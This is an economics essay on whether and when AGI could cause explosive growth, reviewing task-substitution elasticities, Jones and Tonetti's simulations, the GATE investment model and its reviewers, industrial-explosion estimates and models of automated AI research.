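The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, so using any of them as a fixed elasticity for AGI means extrapolating to tasks that become thousands of times cheaper. The true elasticity could be higher in that range if people find ways to do without a scarce task once it becomes extremely expensive, or lower if they reach a minimum amount they cannot do without.

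### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To apply the theory to the US economy, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Workers did the remaining 19 percent of tasks in 2023 but earned 58 percent of income, as the cost disease would predict.

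People's share of tasks fell by about 1.7 percent a year, halving roughly every 40 years. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula above gives growth of 2.4 percent a year, close to the historical rate. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had improved just as much but taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in TFP since then would not have happened.

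These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

One of their theoretical results affects how a modeler should enter an AGI date. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to output. Output rises later, as the machine improves relative to the person. An AI that could do every job at exactly the cost of a human worker would therefore leave output unchanged on the day it arrived. But if AI were already much cheaper than people when it first became able to do a job, output would jump as soon as firms used it.

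For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement:

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Machines keep their lead of 3.6 points a year over people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.
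- **AI is a break with the past.** All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

The numbers above come from the March 2026 version, which Jones and Tonetti label preliminary. In slides from May, Jones gives faster growth for the computer-industry case, with 13 percent in 2040.

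For each speed they also vary whether machines ever do the last tasks. With the historical pattern, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, but then the paths diverge. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and capital receives all income. If 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, growth slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve, and labor receives all income because whatever machines make is practically free. A forecaster who correctly predicts the automation of 97 percent of tasks could therefore still be wrong about whether growth ends up explosive or close to zero.

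In the computer-industry case, growth reaches about 10 percent around 2040, nearly two decades before machines take over the last tasks, so the gap from full automation to 10 percent growth is about minus 20 years. The model has no separate date for when machines first become able to do every task, because a machine takes over a task only when it becomes cheaper than a person.

Both simulations take the speed of automation from the past rather than from an AGI forecast, and a forecaster who expects AGI in the 2030s would reject that assumption. If people's share of tasks instead fell from 19 percent to 1 percent in ten years, the growth formula would give growth of more than 50 percent a year at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, as long as machine output kept pace.

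### Which tasks are bottlenecks after AGI

In Jones and Tonetti's production function every task is essential, so a few that are hard to automate can limit the gains from automating the rest. Their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. It is plausible that people will keep doing these jobs for a long time, but less clear that economic growth depends on all of them, especially professional sports.

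Restrepo's model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount or value of that work does too. It is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics, science and national security. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support, judicial work and academic economics may be supplementary.

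Once AGI exists and computing power keeps growing, Restrepo proves, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. Suppose computers did only some of the bottlenecks. Their output would keep growing while the human part stayed fixed, and shifting some computing power to the human part would eventually become worthwhile. After that, output is approximately

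*Y* = *A* × (computing power + the computing power that human work saves) + the value of supplementary human work

Only the first term in the brackets grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^15 operations per second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007, or growth of about 29 percent a year. If computing power grew at that rate after the last bottleneck was gone, economic growth would fall just short of the 30 percent threshold. But Restrepo's "computing power" also includes the energy and machinery that AI needs for physical work, which may grow more slowly than chips.

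His theorem describes where the economy ends up, but not when it gets there. It assumes that enough computing power can replace even a therapist's human touch. If that is right, the 3 percent of tasks that humans always do in Jones and Tonetti's simulation would either be automated eventually or not hold back growth.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will make most work cheap, and that the scarce input will then be people's capacity to check the work and take responsibility for it. This bottleneck could remain even with very capable AI. Using AI to check AI would give false confidence, because the checker may miss the same errors. By Restrepo's definition, AI that could not check work reliably would not yet be AGI. A forecaster who defines AGI by test scores or cognitive tasks could forecast its arrival earlier, but would then have to add a delay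 for this bottleneck before the growth effects.

### How much automation explosive growth needs

Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In his slides, he says that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to this argument.

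US growth stayed steady through electrification and the spread of computers, which supports Jones's argument. But for decades those technologies left most of the scarce work to people, so they are weak evidence about a technology that would take over most of it in a few years.

The ceilings in the table also support one reply to Jones, which is that growth can be explosive even if the economy cannot grow without limit. The next table shows the share of human tasks that machines would have to perform in unlimited quantity before the ceiling allows ten years of growth at 30 percent a year, a 14-fold rise.

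| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers move | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 68% |

If displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, a decade of explosive growth is possible with people still doing a sixth to almost half of today's tasks. If they can't move and the elasticity is 0.3, almost every task has to be automated. Similarly, in Jones's chain with 20 equal links and an elasticity of 0.3, making 17 links unlimited multiplies output by 2.3 if the displaced workers stop working and by 15 if they move to the other three. Real economies would probably fall in between, because some office workers could learn to install wiring or care for patients within a few years, but many would be unable or unwilling to.

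Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, accepts his framework but disputes the speed. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects robots to be able to do general human labor by around the end of this decade. It argues that the elasticity will hardly matter after that, since the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than human labor. Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in Jones's model almost entirely to his low elasticity, but within the range of the estimates above, the speed of automation matters more. At the historical pace of automating 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.7 increases growth from 2.4 to about 6 percent. Keeping the elasticity at 0.3 and raising the pace to 10 percent a year increases growth to about 15 percent.

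*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The reply also has a weakness, because the ceiling assumes unlimited machine output. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks allows total output to rise at most a hundredfold if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. But if machines produce only ten times as much on the automated tasks as people did, total output rises tenfold, and if they produce a hundred times as much, it rises 53-fold. For total output to grow 30 percent a year for ten years, machines would have to do about 14 times as much of the automated work as people do today. A shortage of chips, robots or power could therefore hold back growth long before the remaining human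 tasks did.

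## How fast AI output is reinvested in chips and machines

Before machines can do many times as much work as people, someone has to build them. Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, the economy can produce labor, which used to be scarce. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production in this way would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research.

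### The limiting growth rate

As explained earlier, growth under full automation equals the share of output that people save and invest (*s*), times the annual output of each unit of capital (*a*), minus the share of capital that wears out each year (*δ*):

*g* = *s* × *a* − *δ*

The same equation gives the growth of the capital stock today, but *a* falls whenever the number of machines grows faster than the number of workers who run them. After full automation, *a* stays constant, and growth can continue at the same rate without any new technology.

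Growth may still be slow after full automation. Today's economy has about 3.5 units of capital for each unit of annual output. If that ratio stayed the same, with 30 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, growth would be 0.3/3.5 − 0.05, or about 3.6 percent a year, only slightly faster than the world economy grows today. If each unit of capital produced one unit of output a year and people saved half of that output, growth with the same depreciation would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.05, or 45 percent a year.

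An AGI date alone does not determine when growth will reach the 30 percent threshold. At today's ratio of capital to output, growth would be only 24 percent even if people saved all their income.

After AGI, output per dollar of capital depends largely on the cost of building a machine worker, meaning the chips and machinery that do one average person's work. *GATE* starts with 3.6 billion workers, $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of annual output worldwide, with capital earning 35 percent of income. In a rough calculation from these values, if machine workers replaced all human workers, the most productive mix would put 35 percent of total capital into ordinary equipment and 65 percent into machine workers. Halving the cost of a machine worker would then raise output per dollar of capital by 57 percent.

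| Cost of a machine worker | Capital per unit of annual output | Growth with 30% saving | Growth with 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6.8 | −0.6% | 2.4% |
| $36,000 | 3.5 | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| $10,000 | 1.5 | 15% | 28% |
| $5,300 | 1.0 | 25% | 45% |

The negative figure means the machines in an economy of machines alone would wear out faster than its savings could replace them. The dollar amounts are low because the average worker worldwide produces about $31,000 a year.

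The table uses 5 percent depreciation for all capital, but Epoch AI assumes that 30 percent of computing hardware wears out each year. If machine workers wore out that fast, average depreciation would be about 21 percent. In the $10,000 row, growth with 50 percent saving would drop from 28 to 12 percent. A forecaster who expects cheap but short-lived chips could therefore predict much slower growth than one who expects durable robots at the same price.

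### GATE's investment loop

Before GATE, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modeled a similar loop in which AI's work adds to what people produce, and a larger world economy has more money to spend on AI. Epoch AI programmed the model and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measured AI's abilities by the share of cognitive tasks it can do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs by value to AI that can do all of them. Davidson assumed how AI spending would grow, whereas GATE derives its growth from a planner's choices.

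Each year, GATE's planner divides world output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. It also divides the available compute between training and running AI. By default, the planner knows in advance the amount of compute that automation will require.

The planner values consumption next year about 5 percent less than consumption today, and values an extra dollar less when people are richer. With the default settings, consumption in the long run grows at

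(net return on investment − 0.05) / 1.45

For the planner to choose 30 percent growth, investment therefore has to earn about 48.5 percent a year after depreciation. With 5 percent depreciation, the limiting growth formula implies that people would then reinvest about 65 percent of output. People who expect to be much richer later want to consume more now, so they don't reinvest everything even when the return is high.

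Money spent on hardware becomes chips, but the cost per chip rises with the speed of construction. If people add a fraction *x* to the world's stock of chips in a year, they pay

((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) / 8

times the value of the existing stock. Adding 10 percent costs about a third more than the ordinary price. Adding 50 percent costs almost four times the ordinary price per chip, and adding 100 percent costs ten times as much. Epoch AI based the time scale on a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Ordinary capital is much easier to expand, and adding 100 percent to it in one year costs only 1.5 times the ordinary price.

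Research increases how much AI work each dollar of chips can do. In the model, computing power per dollar is improving by 27.5 percent a year at the start of 2025, and software efficiency by 70 percent. More research spending speeds up both only slightly. For example, spending ten times as much on software research raises software's rate of improvement by 38 percent, to about 97 percent a year. Progress also gets harder, so once software is ten times as efficient, the same spending improves it at less than half the original rate. Unlike better hardware designs, which improve only new chips, better software also improves existing ones.

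More compute lets AI do more tasks, through the automation function described earlier, and supplies more digital workers for each task. Output rises, so the planner has more to divide the next year. The loop does not include research outside AI, because *GATE* keeps total factor productivity constant. AI in the model therefore never discovers a better drug or a better way to run a factory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the growth estimates too low. Constant productivity also means that growth levels off after full automation, as in the limiting formula, instead of accelerating indefinitely.

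### Growth before full automation

Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE's default simulation, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires 50 to 70 percent automation. They had expected explosive growth at full automation, but not such large effects so early.

These rates are consistent with the ceilings on output from the previous section, because growth depends on how fast the ceiling rises. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks, displaced workers move to other tasks, and ordinary capital keeps up. If AI then takes over another 5 percentage points of tasks in a year, the ceiling rises by about 20 percent. If AI can already do 60 percent of tasks, another 4 points raise the ceiling by 30 percent.

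In the illustrative automation function used earlier, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 percentage points, so adding 5 points requires slightly more than doubling effective compute. Davidson's forecast implies a faster pace, because going from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive work in three years adds about 27 points of cognitive work a year, or 13 points of all work if half of it is cognitive.

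If AI instead took ten years to go from 30 to 35 percent of tasks, the same formula would give growth of about 2 percent a year. A forecast that AI will be able to do 30 percent of tasks in 2029 is therefore not enough to get a growth rate from GATE's results.

Epoch AI built three optional restraints into the model, and Potlogea and Ho switched on all of them at once:

- **Undervalued research.** AI developers cannot capture all the benefits of their research, so the planner invests as if only a tenth of research spending had any effect.
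- **Uncertain investors.** The planner starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks.
- **Immobile workers.** People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three restraints, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still passes 30 percent at around the point where AI can do every task. If explosive growth means growth above 30 percent a year, it therefore starts before AGI in the default simulation and at about the same time as AGI in the restrained one.

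The third restraint is harsher than is likely in practice, since at least some displaced workers would find other work. The other two are harder to judge, because no one has measured what share of the value of AI research goes to its developers or how likely investors think full automation is.

### The default path and the actual economy

In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Actual growth in 2025 was about 3 percent. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the 2027 figure far too high to be plausible. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth that fast in 2027 at about one in a thousand.

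The gap is even larger for investment. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. Epoch AI estimates that actual spending on computing hardware in 2024 was $200 billion, less than 1 percent of that. A fivefold increase by 2026 would bring spending to only 4 percent of the model's figure. The $500 billion planned in total for OpenAI's Stargate data center project is 2 percent of it.

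The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that did all their work would produce comparable value each year. Reaching full automation even a few months sooner could justify trillions of dollars of spending now. Epoch AI noted in its announcement of *GATE* that the planner invests before AI produces much value, because it anticipates the later returns.

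Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for why actual investors spend so much less. Undervalued research explains little, since adding it to the model barely changes investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty as well lowers investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still about $16 trillion. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be cheap, or find such a radical change hard to believe. The model could also be wrong in ways that investors can see. One plausible error is its assumption that software can do physical work without robots, which Epoch AI says produces some unrealistic predictions.

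Potlogea and Ho see the difference as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. It is at least as good evidence that the default settings are wrong, since investors who agreed with the model could make enormous profits by acting on it. The difference also affects the growth results, because GATE's 20 percent growth at 30 percent automation occurs in an economy that spends a fifth or more of its output on AI from the first year. If people spend far less, compute grows more slowly, so AI takes over tasks more slowly, and growth at the same level of automation is lower.

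The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it for treating hardware and software as different kinds of investment and for including human bottlenecks. He noted that in sufficiently complete markets, private investors would make the same choices as the planner, except where the benefits of research spill over to others. He recommended adding taxes and subsidies to the model, because small changes in the incentive to invest can have large effects on timing. These changes could raise or lower investment, since companies racing for a monopoly may invest more than is good for society.

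Golub also objected to the fixed elasticity between tasks. At first, AI that does routine work makes experienced professionals more productive, but better AI may later replace or even supervise them. Several of the model's main predictions might change if the elasticity changed as AI improved.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE was better than Davidson's model at representing how people would earn money from automation and invest it in chip factories. His main criticism was that GATE in effect ignores superhuman performance, so it leaves out the possibility that AI much faster or more capable than people might speed up research or find quicker ways to build chip factories. When Greenblatt ran GATE's 95th percentile scenario, the results were much less aggressive than his own median expectation. His comparison is rough, since he spent about three hours on the review and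 was unsure whether he had understood every setting.

Benzell and Fradkin made the opposite criticism, that the model rules out slow growth. With the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, Benzell still got world growth of 10 percent within about a decade. Fradkin found that a modest change in the range of compute over which automation happens delayed the growth surge by a year, and there is little evidence for any particular range.

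Benzell mainly recommended letting users set the saving rate themselves. The planner's preferences affect growth mostly by determining how much people save, and Benzell thinks they do this unrealistically. Automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. This change would help convert an AGI date into a growth date, because a modeler could enter actual AI investment, project it forward, and keep the rest of GATE's loop.

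The failure of the default path is strong evidence against its dates but much weaker evidence against the reinvestment loop, because the loop can run at any level of investment.

### How quickly machines could reproduce

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) instead starts from the physical requirements of production. It calculates the fastest rate at which about 400 industries could grow together if machines did all the work, using existing production methods. The calculation uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others. An aluminum smelter, for instance, buys electricity and ore. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

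Binder estimates that physical output would double roughly every year. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the estimate changes as he adds more realistic assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, factories used as much as today | Doubling time, factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labor is free, all output is reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
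| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter service, buildings 6 months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption slows growth more than any of the physical limits. With all the assumptions in place, growth is about 26 percent a year if factories run as many hours as they do today and 38 percent if they run day and night. The 30 percent threshold for explosive growth falls between these rates, so whether this economy ever reaches it depends on how many hours its factories run.

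Robots and computing make little difference because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works almost around the clock does work that would cost about $260,000 a year at a human wage of $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Each robot replaces about four full-time workers. Including a share of a data center, the cost is about $11,000 per worker replaced.

This is close to the $10,000 row of the earlier table of machine-worker costs, where reinvesting everything would give growth of about 61 percent a year, compared with 75 percent in Binder's corresponding estimate. The two calculations use very different data, so their rough agreement is reassuring, but both assume a low price for machine workers. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, Binder's doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years, even before counting mining, delays and consumption.

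Chip production is the main point of dispute. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be very hard, because the industry is complex and its factories take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, so building a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. But he had not studied chipmaking in detail, and conceded that a broader industry category could hide a bottleneck. GATE's adjustment costs fit the reader's view, because they make doubling the stock of chips in a year ten times as expensive.

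In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows producers to speed up reproduction by changing their methods, for instance by using cheaper buildings that don't last as long. He estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with full reinvestment. He also thinks a few tasks that only people can do would not stop growth early on. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The ceiling formula gives the same limit with an elasticity of zero, the least favorable value.

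These doubling times apply to an economy already built for making machines. Machinery would make up 17 percent of its output, up from 1 percent today, and construction almost 20 percent, up from 5 percent. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would fall sharply. Measured GDP could therefore pass a threshold later than physical output does, or not at all.

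A simple calculation shows how much the reproduction time affects the gap. Suppose the world has 3.6 billion human workers and 20 million robots, each of which does the work of four people. The number of robots doubles at regular intervals, the number of human workers stays the same, and output grows as fast as the combined workforce.

| Doubling time of the robot workforce | Time until growth passes 10% a year | Time until growth passes 30% a year |
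|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 years | 7.7 years | 13.8 years |
| 3 years | 14.4 years | Never |

The timeline starts when the first 20 million robots are at work, which could be several years after AGI arrives. If the robot workforce doubles every year, economic growth passes 30 percent while people still do most of the work. If it doubles every two years, economic growth passes 30 percent only after robots do more than twice as much work as people. If it doubles every three years, the robot workforce grows by only 26 percent a year, so economic growth never reaches 30 percent.

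## What happens when AI automates research

Research can improve the machines an economy builds, while building more robots only adds to the machines it already knows how to make. If AI does the research, each better AI can help produce the next one sooner. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the economic transformation from automating production, but might not be enough to cause that transformation on its own.

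### The ideas equation

Growth theorists commonly describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

new ideas per year = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas found so far.
- *R* is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- *λ* measures duplication. At *λ* = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. At *λ* = 0.5 they find only 41 percent more, because they repeat each other's work.
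- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

*g* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If research input grows at a steady rate *n*, technological growth settles at *λn*/*β*. If research input stops growing, technological growth slows toward zero.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. With *λ* = 1, they estimated a *β* of about 3.1 for the whole economy. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet *β* for chips is only about 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so each improvement made the next only slightly harder.

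If *β* is 3.1, research input would have to grow by about 31 percent a year to keep productivity growing at 10 percent a year, and nearly double every year to keep it growing at 30 percent. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for long, but the supply of AI researchers might, since effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. If AI can do every step of research, automation could therefore bring years of rapid growth while compute keeps expanding.

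For growth to accelerate without any outside help, technology has to raise research input by itself. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in technology raises research input by *m* percent, because better AI does more research on the same chips. Growth then accelerates if

*λm* / *β* > 1

If *λm* exceeds *β* by 0.5, each doubling of technology takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years, which economists call a singularity. If *λm* falls short of *β* by 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

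No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually slow growth long before the singularity and produce an S-shaped curve. Forecasters can still use the condition to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down while the parameters stay constant.

*A* can stand for the efficiency of AI software or for technology in general, and forecasters often merge three different events:

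1. AI software improves itself faster and faster.
2. Technology improves faster across the economy, including in medicine, energy and farming.
3. GDP growth speeds up, as firms adopt the new technology and build the equipment it needs.

### AI software that improves itself

The first event could happen without any new chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The standard ideas equation adds up researchers, which implies that enough weak ones could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency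 is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

AI efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit research. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the total amount of AI labor stays the same because the same chips have to cover all of them.

The condition for each part is a return greater than one:

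efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − *σ*) × growth of research input)

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets to 0.61, the default in *GATE*. Based on pooled estimates, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is the ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is just above the threshold.

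No one has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is how long a task takes a human when an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing it. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work it couldn't do before. About 46 percent of the growth in time horizons comes from better software, and the rest from more compute. Software alone would therefore shrink the share of work only humans can do by more than two thirds a year, giving a capability return of 3.45.

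Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability, and has more confidence in the finding that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year, which would put the efficiency return between 0.1 and 1.4. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration.

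The baseline figure of 1.07 also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, although compute for experiments has grown even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both and assumes that total research effort has tripled each year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by that rate gives a return of 0.84, below the threshold. The model also has an omission that works in the other direction, since it treats AI with better research judgment than any human only as more efficient.

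### From software to the rest of technology

Even if software research cannot sustain acceleration alone, it may do so together with other research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let more AIs do research.

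A hypothetical network of two sectors shows how the threshold works. Suppose that 1 percent better software raises the yearly output of new software ideas by 0.8 percent, and that the corresponding figure for hardware is 0.3 percent. Both are below one, so each sector would slow down if left to itself. Now suppose that 1 percent better technology in either sector also raises the output of ideas in the other by 0.4 percent. Growth accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the two shortfalls from one:

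0.4 × 0.4 > (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.3)

The left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.14, so the two sectors together cross the threshold. With cross-effects of 0.35, the left side would be 0.12 and growth would settle. For larger networks, the equivalent test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects exceeds one.

Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues write the combined condition for AI progress to accelerate as a sum that must exceed 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7, extra spending on training compute and data adds 0.2, and extra spending on research compute adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The last two terms are zero if better AI does not raise output.

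In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads the economy to a singularity within six years. If GDP growth started at 3 percent six years before the singularity and rose in inverse proportion to the time left, it would pass 10 percent after about 4.2 years and 30 percent after about 5.4 years. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, so a forecaster watching GDP in the first three years would see growth of no more than 6 percent.

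In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for World Commerce Review, Davidson and colleagues put the threshold for explosive growth at 13 percent of tasks automated, which they acknowledge may seem surprisingly low. The figure is this low partly because they assume an elasticity of one between tasks, which rules out the bottlenecks described earlier. That makes it a poor guide to how much automation the actual economy would need. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

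### How AI can pass AGI while growth stays ordinary

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Software progress can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. Broad capabilities may lag because practical work offers less training data or because its results are harder to check.

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, where results are easy to check, than in most practical work. Genewein and colleagues point to hundreds of mathematical papers that AI generated in a single batch in 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8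 percent over the next three years.

AI companies can fund a software acceleration without a booming economy. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors finance much of their spending, so they can buy more chips and train better models while their industry is still a small part of world output.

If a forecaster defines AGI by tests of reasoning or coding, narrow progress alone could be enough to reach it. The stricter definition used here requires AI to be able to do all human work, so broad capabilities have to catch up first. Even then, growth could stay ordinary for some time, because people still have to build robots, and new ideas raise output only as they accumulate. In the Anthropic Institute model from Korinek and colleagues, AI makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030.

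Faster software progress can also widen the gap. Suppose AGI requires a thousand times more effective compute than AI has now. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI arrives in three years. Suppose also that annual economic growth passes 10 percent in year five, once factories have built enough robots, so the gap is two years. If automated research instead delivers the whole thousandfold gain in one year, but the robots still take until year five, the gap doubles to four years. Growth would probably pass 10 percent sooner too, because more efficient software lets existing chips do more work, but the speed at which factories can build robots would limit how much sooner.

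### What could hold automated research back

AI companies use much of their computing power to test ideas. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training. If experiments are essential, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labor replaces compute, using two versions of the production function and data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their estimates ranged from an elasticity of substitution near zero, where more researchers are useless without more compute, to one high enough that researchers can easily replace compute. Data from four companies over a decade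 are too limited to show which estimate is right.

One reply is that AI companies can buy more compute as their revenue grows. That could keep progress accelerating, but chip production would limit its pace, so the expansion would take years rather than the months of a software explosion.

Outside AI, research often has to wait for physical trials. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are trials, AI that did everything else instantly would make development only 1.7 times as fast. Better predictions can make up for some of this. Bazzichi and colleagues cite models in which AI ranks candidate molecules before costly testing. If twice as many of the drugs entering trials worked, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs. But the first of them would still spend six years in trials, so trials are likely to delay the growth date even where they don't limit growth in the long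 run.

Hao and colleagues (2026) studied natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, though more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. The range of topics studied narrowed by 4.6 percent. But AI has also opened up neglected areas. After the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, automating research at first encourages firms to try more radical ideas. Beyond a certain point, more automation can push them toward small improvements, because competitors replace each invention sooner and a risky breakthrough earns less. Counting discoveries could then overstate how fast technology is improving.

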